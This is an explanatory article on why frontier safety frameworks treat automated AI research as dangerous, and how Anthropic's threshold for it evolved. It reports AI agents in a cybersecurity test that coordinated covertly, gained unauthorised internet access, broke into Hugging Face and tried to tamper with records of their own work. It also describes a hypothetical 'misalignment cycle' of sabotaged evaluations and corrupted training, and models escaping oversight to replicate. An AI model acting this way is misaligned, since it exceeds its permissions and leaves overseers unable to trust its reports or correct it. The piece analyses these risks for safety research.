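# AI research automation as an indirect harm in frontier safety frameworks

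## Why is faster AI research treated as a danger?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy that links dangerous abilities in its most capable models to the safeguards it will apply. Most of the dangers in these policies are easy to picture, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the systems that run a power grid. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers and engineers, or that make AI progress much faster. The companies place this ability beside weapons and cyberattacks because of what it may lead to, although building the next model sooner does not itself injure anyone.

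METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more have since joined them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve frameworks, including those from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

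The frameworks share several terms. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what result. A company uses it to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, use or observed effect at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, help the company judge how close a model is to a threshold. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Others protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter its behavior, including its refusals, so eleven of METR's twelve frameworks cover preventing weight theft. Most of the frameworks also name conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

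### Direct and indirect harm

Amazon's framework covers both a direct and an indirect threat. In the direct case, a person without specialist training asks a model how to make a pathogen. The model guides them through each step as a patient expert would, correcting mistakes, and the person makes the agent and releases it. A model meets Amazon's threshold if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and would add materially to what an internet search already offers. One user and one model are enough to cause this harm, and it is fairly clear where a safeguard could prevent it.

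Automating AI research does not directly harm anyone. An AI system proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and reads the results, and the company ends up with a better AI model. Amazon sets its threshold for this capability at the point where AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. It explains the danger by describing what those later models would do, such as speed up work on enhanced weapons or cyberattack methods. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) adds the concern that covert sabotage becomes possible when each model improves the next with little human oversight.

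California law counts a risk as catastrophic when a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Unlike a weapon, a faster research programme cannot cause such harm until somebody misuses a later model or a later model acts on its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that officials have also linked automated AI research to different harms. A US National Security Memorandum called for tests of whether models can automate the development of other models with cyber, biological, chemical or autonomous malicious capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the sources of loss of control.

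The case for giving automated AI research its own threshold has to show that harm might not be prevented if a company waits and tests the later, dangerous model once it exists. That model might arrive too soon or in the hands of a thief, tests of it might be untrustworthy, or it might give its owner so much power that nobody could restrain them. Meta's framework came close to the view that waiting is enough. It treated automated AI research as an "enabling capability" to consider when judging cyber and biological risks, and gave it no threshold.

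Many researchers take at least part of that case seriously. Lermen (2026) reports that Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from industry and academia, and that 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when it would happen.

### From autonomous replication to AI research

When companies drafted the first frameworks in 2023, worries about AI autonomy centred on a model escaping and replicating autonomously, which means copying itself across servers, managing its own deployment and earning the money to keep running. Magic, an AI coding company, describes one version in its policy, in which a model with access to its own weights commits cybercrime and spends the proceeds on more copies of itself. This is a direct threat model because the escaped system itself does the damage.

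Warnings about AI long treated replication and self-improvement together. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have warned of both as a possible threat to humanity's existence. METR's first survey of the frameworks, in August 2024, also listed them together. METR had separated them by December 2025, when it named automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattack as the three most common threat models and put replication among the abilities that only some companies evaluate. By then, OpenAI had placed replication on a list of topics that need more study, while it tracked AI self-improvement with full thresholds.

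Part of the reason is probably practical. To replicate, a model has to obtain its weights, find computers and money, and stay out of reach, all against its developer's wishes, whereas a model that does research has its developer's full cooperation, and companies already use such models every day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still treat something like replication as a possible late stage of automated research, in which systems that have escaped human oversight might leave their operators' computers and form persistent networks that are hard to contain. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

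### Progress that outruns safeguards

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The simplest route from faster research to catastrophe requires much less. A developer uses AI systems to speed up its research, and dangerous abilities arrive earlier. The work needed to make those abilities safe does not speed up as much. Before it catches up, someone uses one of those abilities to cause harm, such as a terrorist with a model that can help with virology or a criminal group with one that can find software flaws. Nobody intends harm until that last step, and the developer may have followed all its usual procedures.

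Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of AI progress matters for safety because "it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond may fall behind.

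Frontier safety frameworks depend on a company having time to test a model, think about the results and apply safeguards before the next model arrives. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that with faster progress, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in ability than it does today. Tests that suited the old model may then give little information about the new one. Governments under time pressure may do nothing, or they may impose restrictions that are too broad or that they cannot enforce.

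The argument depends on the claim that protection lags behind new dangers. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, safety research may also lag because its results are harder to measure. Capabilities researchers can see whether a score went up, but researchers trying to make a model honest cannot be sure that it has not merely learned to hide its misbehaviour.

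The claim looks weaker for digital threats. In cybersecurity, both attack and repair happen in software, and Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace with each other, although slow human procedures may still delay defenders. Physical bottlenecks might also protect everyone for a while. New technologies need experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval, so even very capable AI systems may not develop them quickly. AI systems may also surpass people in hacking or mathematics long before they do so in general, which would give society more time. But bottlenecks only help to the extent that they slow attackers, and an attacker who has to make a pathogen once faces fewer of them than a health service that has to deliver millions of doses.

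### Stolen weights

A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, or a rival with help from an insider could steal the weights of a model that is good at AI research. The thief could then run the model without the developer's restrictions and use it to improve itself or design a successor. After several rounds, the thief would have models that are more dangerous than the stolen one and that nobody else has tested or prepared for.

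Stealing a model that can do AI research differs from stealing any other model because the thief may in time gain abilities that the stolen model never had. A stolen model with expert knowledge of pathogens, by comparison, gives the thief that knowledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which Google DeepMind reasons similarly. Unrestricted access to a model that can do AI research could help a hostile actor advance to even more powerful models, which could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to and govern them.

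However, a thief would need more than the model's weights to speed up AI research. The research depends on experiments that need a great deal of computing power. Running the stolen model also takes a great deal of computing power, so the number of artificial researchers it provides depends on how many chips the thief controls. Google DeepMind raises another doubt in the same passages, where it says it expects acceleration to come from systems of models that a company has built into its workflows, "rather than the model alone". A thief who takes the weights doesn't get those workflows.

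Some of the missing know-how could leak by other means. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and the company redacted much of the report. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions, which ETV Bharat reproduces, were partly commercial, but he also feared "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The most worrying thief is a large state with its own AI industry, because it already has chips and trained staff and may mainly lack the model. A small criminal group that stole the same weights would probably gain much less.

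### Research that humans cannot check

In the argument about oversight, the danger comes from the AI systems that do the research and the shrinking share of their work that people examine, not from outsiders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight because AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential. It can also reduce the oversight provided, because a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code they need to spot mistakes.

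*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how human review weakens in practice. People see only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have filtered it. At Anthropic, people read about 50 records of agent activity a week, drawn from those flagged by automated monitors. The volume of work pushes reviewers to approve it without real scrutiny or to hand the reviewing to more AI agents. Once AI agents set research priorities as well as carry them out, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

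An oversight gap by itself lets ordinary errors through, which could be serious if an error is in a safety test. The catastrophic scenario also involves misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a company unknowingly uses a misaligned system for its research. The system influences how the next model learns, perhaps by corrupting the training data, distorting the reward model that scores answers during training, or slowing the research that would expose the problem. It might also sabotage the evaluations so that the successor looks safe. The company then gives the more capable successor the same job, perhaps with more authority. Waiting to test the later model would not help then, because the misaligned system would have influenced the tests.

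Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Undetected misalignment seems quite possible. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. There is also good evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits set for them. Chan and colleagues recount a case in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

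That incident is relevant to whether companies can contain their agents, but it does not show a model shaping its successor. That would be harder, because the influence would have to survive further training, push consistently in one direction, and get past every remaining check. Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle as illustrative.

Automation may also narrow the oversight gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human workforce would accept. AI tools could do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend that time on review. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human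 intervention. Pistillo and colleagues would answer that the danger arises before full automation, because in their view it grows as agents become more capable, better at concealing misalignment and more deeply embedded in the research.

### A sudden shift in power

Faster AI research could be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and nobody stole anything. The first state, company or small group within either to automate research could improve its models faster than everyone else and turn that lead into some other advantage, until the institutions that would normally restrain it could no longer do so. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink and outperform the rest.

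Faster AI research could concentrate power in several ways. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with privileged or secret access to the strongest systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Over a longer period, a government that automates its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or consolidate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a company keeps its most advanced systems for internal use, power could concentrate there without anyone outside noticing. Conflict might also break out before anyone has a lead, since rivals who expect one could threaten or take preemptive action.

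The step from better AI to power over other people is doubtful. A lead in research has to become a lead in weapons, money or influence, and the physical bottlenecks that slow other technologies would slow this too. The lead also has to last, because competitors who copy the methods or catch up within months can preserve the existing balance of power. Chan and colleagues add that gains in areas where defence has the advantage could make relations between states more stable.

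This worry is in some tension with the one about theft. Tight security around model weights keeps them from hostile states and criminals, but it also helps the leading company stay ahead. Someone who fears a single dominant developer more than a foreign thief might weigh such security differently, and would probably put more effort into outside supervision of the developer.

### The benefits objection

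Faster research would also bring forward the benefits AI might have. Amazon begins its description of the threshold by noting that automated research could speed up capabilities that matter for solving global challenges. Chan and colleagues think medical cures could arrive years or decades sooner. The research organisation Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, adds material abundance and better tools for coordination and government. On this view, delay also harms people, and a policy that treats acceleration only as a risk ignores that harm.

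The objection is stronger for protective work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers prepare lists of safety research for automated researchers to do, and cites OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment programme as an example. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI forecasting, which might help predict when and how someone will attempt an attack with a biological or chemical weapon. If such forecasting is easier to automate than the weapons expertise, faster research leaves society safer at any given level of threat.

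The balance between offensive and defensive gains matters more than speed itself. But even if AI accelerates all research equally, it can do harm when some of the protective work is not research. As a hypothetical example, suppose that at today's pace a dangerous ability would take ten years of research, while the defence against it would take six years of research plus two years of manufacture and distribution. The defence would be ready after eight years, two years before the threat. If AI made all research four times faster but didn't speed up manufacture and distribution, the threat would arrive after two and a half years and the defence after three and a half, leaving society exposed for a year.

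Acceleration helps with other numbers. If the defence had needed twelve years of research, the threat would have had a head start of four years at the old pace, but only two and a half at the new one. The example favours the attacker by assuming that the attacker needs no manufacturing time. Still, it suggests that a faster pace is most dangerous where a defence would otherwise have arrived first and where much of the work of putting it in place happens at human speed.

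Many abilities help both attackers and defenders, which makes the balance between them hard to predict. A system that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or a defender fix the flaw, and much depends on whether defenders can use it first. An advantage for offence does not always lead to catastrophe. Some scholars argue that the spread of nuclear weapons has made war less likely through deterrence, though others dispute this. But deterrence would do little against a terrorist who does not fear retaliation, or against an AI system outside anyone's control.

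The objection shows that acceleration is not a harm in itself. It is weaker against a threshold, which requires only that severe harm be likely enough without stronger safeguards. A company can accept that and still expect large benefits. The protective gains also depend on choices that companies have not yet made. Researchers can use the time that automation saves for oversight or, just as well, for advancing capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that advancing capabilities would increase the need for oversight.

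## How much could automation speed up AI progress?

The routes from automated research to catastrophe depend, to differing degrees, on how much AI progress speeds up. People who argue about this often mean different things. The most modest claim is that researchers produce more when AI helps them. A stronger claim is that AI progress accelerates, so new abilities arrive sooner. The strongest is that the acceleration sustains itself, because each model speeds up work on its successor so much that progress keeps getting faster even if a company adds no people or chips.

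Showing that AI does some research tasks is not enough to show that progress will speed up, because each step between the two needs its own evidence. In September 2026, some readers took an Anthropic chart of its automated research as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, that automating tasks is different from automating research as a whole, and that none of this guarantees faster progress.

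Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into better AI, while others reserve it for feedback that causes faster-than-exponential growth or needs no humans. "Intelligence explosion" also varies in meaning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it for abilities that go to infinity in a finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances happening within months or less, which someone could expect even if they thought infinite abilities were impossible.

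### Productive researchers and faster progress

There is fair evidence that AI helps researchers, although most of it is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, so the effect on productivity is clearly trending upward, even if its current size is uncertain.

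Higher output may not speed up progress much. Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They ship software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are. He also worries that researchers who consult the same few models will converge on the same ideas. A company could then run far more experiments but learn only a little more from them.

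A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more direct measure of progress. METR analysed 82 improvements from the contest, which together made training 33 times faster (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*). Each one-percent gain took people about 16 hours, most of which went into ideas that failed. AI agents had contributed little. METR then tested six AI models on a version that people had already optimised heavily. This is a hard test because the easy gains were gone, but companies at the frontier are often in the same position.

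### The feedback loop

The argument for a self-sustaining acceleration starts from the fact that companies can copy AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems would then find still better algorithms. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) focuses on software improvements alone because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while new chips require factories that take years to build.

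A simple model shows when such a loop speeds up. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Let X be all the research anyone has done so far. The model makes two assumptions:

- Efficiency depends on cumulative research: A = X^r.
- AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each month is proportional to A.

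The number r measures the return to research. To double A, researchers must multiply X by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The AI workforce also becomes twice as productive with each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the second doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research, but the workforce is twice as productive, so it takes about 5.3 months. If r is 0.7, the second doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research and takes about 8.1 months with the same workforce.

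| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.0 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 6.0 months | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

In the model, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. The doubling times then shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, which gives an absurd result. With r at 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times within about 55 months.

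No real process could do that, and the model produces that result only by leaving a lot out. It omits any limit on software efficiency, experiments that need computing power, tasks that only humans can do, and the time it takes to train a new model. It also ignores the effort wasted when many researchers pursue the same idea. It keeps r constant and treats efficiency as if it were the same as ability, although running today's models more efficiently may not enable them to do anything new. Because it starts after full automation, it cannot help predict when automation will happen.

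### Limits on the loop

#### Diminishing returns

In most fields, ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues give the examples of computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. They also cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. At those values, each doubling of efficiency would still take more research than the last, but after full automation the AI workforce would grow more than fast enough to compensate.

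These values may not last. AI agents may be collecting the easiest gains first, which *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares to a robot helping with an apple harvest. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part becomes the bottleneck.

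#### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would also run on chips, so a company that used all its computing power to run millions of them would have none left for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how much a shortage of computing power would limit the acceleration. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily a company can replace computing power with research labour. When the elasticity is high, clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. When it is near zero, the two work in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so adding researchers is useless without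 more computing power. The paper's baseline model suggests that computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips might not stop the acceleration. An alternative model, which allows for larger experiments as frontier models grow, gives an elasticity of about zero.

The two results conflict, although both come from the same limited data on research computing and wages. They differ in whether they assume researchers must test an idea on a model close to full size. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about how a method works at the frontier, but that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. Forethought's summary of Eth and Davidson's paper adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, which would ease the shortage of computing as the loop continued. That helps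 only if efficiency improves at least as fast as the experiments grow.

Better models also bring in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, and the extra computing power produces better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other, so together they could make growth explosive. The economic loop is slower because it requires factories, power stations and planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

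#### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing. The project becomes about ten times faster. Further improvements in how AI does that work won't help much, because people still need a week for the rest. To reach a hundredfold speed-up, AI has to take over nine-tenths of that last week as well.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a formal model in which technological progress makes AI research cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, cheaper AI labour cannot make up for a shortage of people on the human-only tasks, so the speed-up from automation depends heavily on how quickly that share shrinks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

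Nobody has good data on which tasks people will keep doing. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that can be clearly specified, while people keep the tasks in between that are hard to formalise, such as deciding what is worth doing next. He thinks this is good because it keeps people in a position to oversee the research. Human involvement therefore limits the speed-up and also reduces the danger of losing control.

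#### Training time

The simple model assumes that improvements feed back into research continuously. In practice, a developer trains a new model from scratch, which takes three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and shows that abilities cannot shoot up towards infinity unless it rapidly approaches zero.

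Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed, because each generation can bring a bigger improvement than the last. Developers can also shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by finding algorithms that need shorter training runs. No one knows how far these methods could go. A three-month cycle would also give a company a regular point to stop and test the new model, though each test would have to cover a larger jump in ability.

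### Estimates of the speed-up

The most detailed forecast of progress after full automation is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It combines guesses about how much automation speeds up software progress at first, the value of r, how far software is from its ultimate limits, and how much effort is wasted when many AI systems work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

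Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months if r is 1.9, but more than four years if r is 1.2. A tenfold increase within a year and a half would require a high r, a faster first doubling, or both.

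Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better, so r is 1. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

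One estimate of how close companies are compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If engineers went from no gain to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

Small changes to the inputs change this result a lot. If the true gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey, productivity rose by only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger. Even that may overstate the effect, because research needs more than labour. On the other hand, if r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough. The average may also hide a recent rise, since each new point of ability has probably helped researchers more than the one before.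 In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply less than twice as strong. Much of that gap would close if the fourfold productivity gain is as inflated as they suspect. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

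Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Evidence that progress has already accelerated

METR's autumn report on Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI progress, and not only raising researchers' output. Smith (2026) quotes its main findings in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it saw in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders cannot fully check the report because it relies on Anthropic's own index of ability and on unpublished data. Even with training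 compute ruled out, other causes such as more staff or more chips for experiments could explain part of the acceleration, and METR's 80% is a guess at AI's share.

Naam, writing before METR's report appeared, had seen no sign of an acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each further gain costs more than the last, which suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Their finding is compatible with METR's because AI and rapidly rising spending can together speed up a company's progress. An acceleration that needs ever more money would slow when the money ran out.

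The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automation. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from unreliable arithmetic to solving major open problems. The comparison seems strongest for work that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for choosing a new architecture, where checking the choice may require an expensive training run.

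In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's report, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many others remain sceptical. In interviews with 25 AI researchers, academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at frontier companies did (Field, 2026, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

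### A speed-up that fades

Most of this dispute is about whether an acceleration would sustain itself, but even one that faded could be dangerous. Suppose that automation at first makes research ten times faster, so that software efficiency doubles in 0.6 months instead of six, and that r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about a third longer than the last, and the acceleration fades. But the first eight doublings would take about 17 months instead of four years. A company that had planned its safeguards around the old pace would have two and a half years less to prepare than it expected. Thresholds based on a multiple of the normal pace, such as Anthropic's, can therefore be met without an intelligence explosion.

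The tenfold start in this example is an assumption that present evidence does not establish. It also matters which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which affect the wider world. The loop needs only the narrow ones. This is one reason AI might surpass people in hacking and mathematics well before it does in biology, where it may have to learn from slow and expensive experiments.

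## What is Anthropic's case for its threshold?

Under Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can be enough to reach the threshold for AI research. Anthropic introduced this threshold in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since, and its reasons for the threshold have also changed. At first the company mainly feared that new dangers would arrive faster than it could test for them. Since February 2026 it has put more weight on threats to international security, and it has moved part of its concern about lost oversight into a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems.

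### The 2024 threshold

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication but none for AI research. Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint, a level of ability that prompts further testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the replication abilities it first had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic or could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute.

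Anthropic said it set the threshold because such a model could lead to "rapid and unpredictable advances in AI capabilities and associated risks". In the changelog it added that these advances could end up "outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". Anthropic did not name an attacker, a weapon or a victim in making this argument. It also saw the threshold as a possible early warning that models would soon automate research in other fields, an idea that became much more important in 2026.

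Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of frontier models, which counts better algorithms as well as more training compute, grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It would count two years of that growth within a single year as a dramatic acceleration. That would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic (2024) rounded down to a threshold of roughly 1,000-fold, observed or projected.

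Because the threshold was hard to test directly, Anthropic relied on the easier checkpoint. If a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it had not reached the threshold.

A model that reached the threshold would need at least AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security, which protects model weights mainly against criminals and other attackers without state backing. Anthropic expected to need protection against states as well, especially after a dramatic acceleration, and a strong written case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. The safeguards therefore addressed theft and misalignment, although Anthropic's stated reason for the threshold was about speed.

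### AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two to make clear which abilities needed more than ASL-3 safeguards. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to automate an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration, with the same 1,000-fold test. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against states, and Anthropic expected to need a similar written case.

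Anthropic wrote in the changelog for version 2.2, released in May 2025, that the threat models relevant to AI R&D-4 generally involve "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems and do not depend on stolen weights. This explains the low threshold, because a model at the level of a junior researcher might speed up progress only a little, but a company that uses it widely gives it access to code, data and experiments. Tighter security around the weights would do little to prevent such sabotage, so the written case was the more relevant safeguard.

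The AI R&D-4 threshold proved hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still judged that its newest model had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### International security and the balance of power

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, replacing the test based on an entry-level researcher with a broader threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". This covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

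For now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It thinks this work probably suits the strengths of current AI systems, and it finds ability in AI research easier to assess than in the other fields. It also argues that AI research alone could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. A developer that waited for a model able to design new weapons might therefore be too late, because a model that was only good at improving other models might soon produce one.

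Anthropic's 2024 case was about a developer that cannot keep up with its own models. Its newer argument is about what happens between countries when someone gets far ahead, and it would apply even if the developer tested every model thoroughly.

It is also harder to support. Anthropic names the fields but doesn't explain how a lead in robotics, for example, would turn into a catastrophe. Physical bottlenecks would slow progress in energy, robotics and most weapons, so the claim that AI research would make every other threat develop very quickly is more convincing for cyberweapons than for power stations.

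### Replacing researchers or doubling progress

Version 3.0 contained only a rough test. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April 2026 it replaced this with two more detailed tests, and it amended them in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches the threshold if it determines that either of these is true:

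- Its models could fully substitute for all of its Research Scientists and Research Engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

Replacing every researcher is a much stricter requirement than AI R&D-4, because the models would have to do the work of the most senior staff as well as the most junior. The threshold depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could reach it without dismissing anyone. The cost limit excludes models that could do the work in principle but would be too expensive to use at scale.

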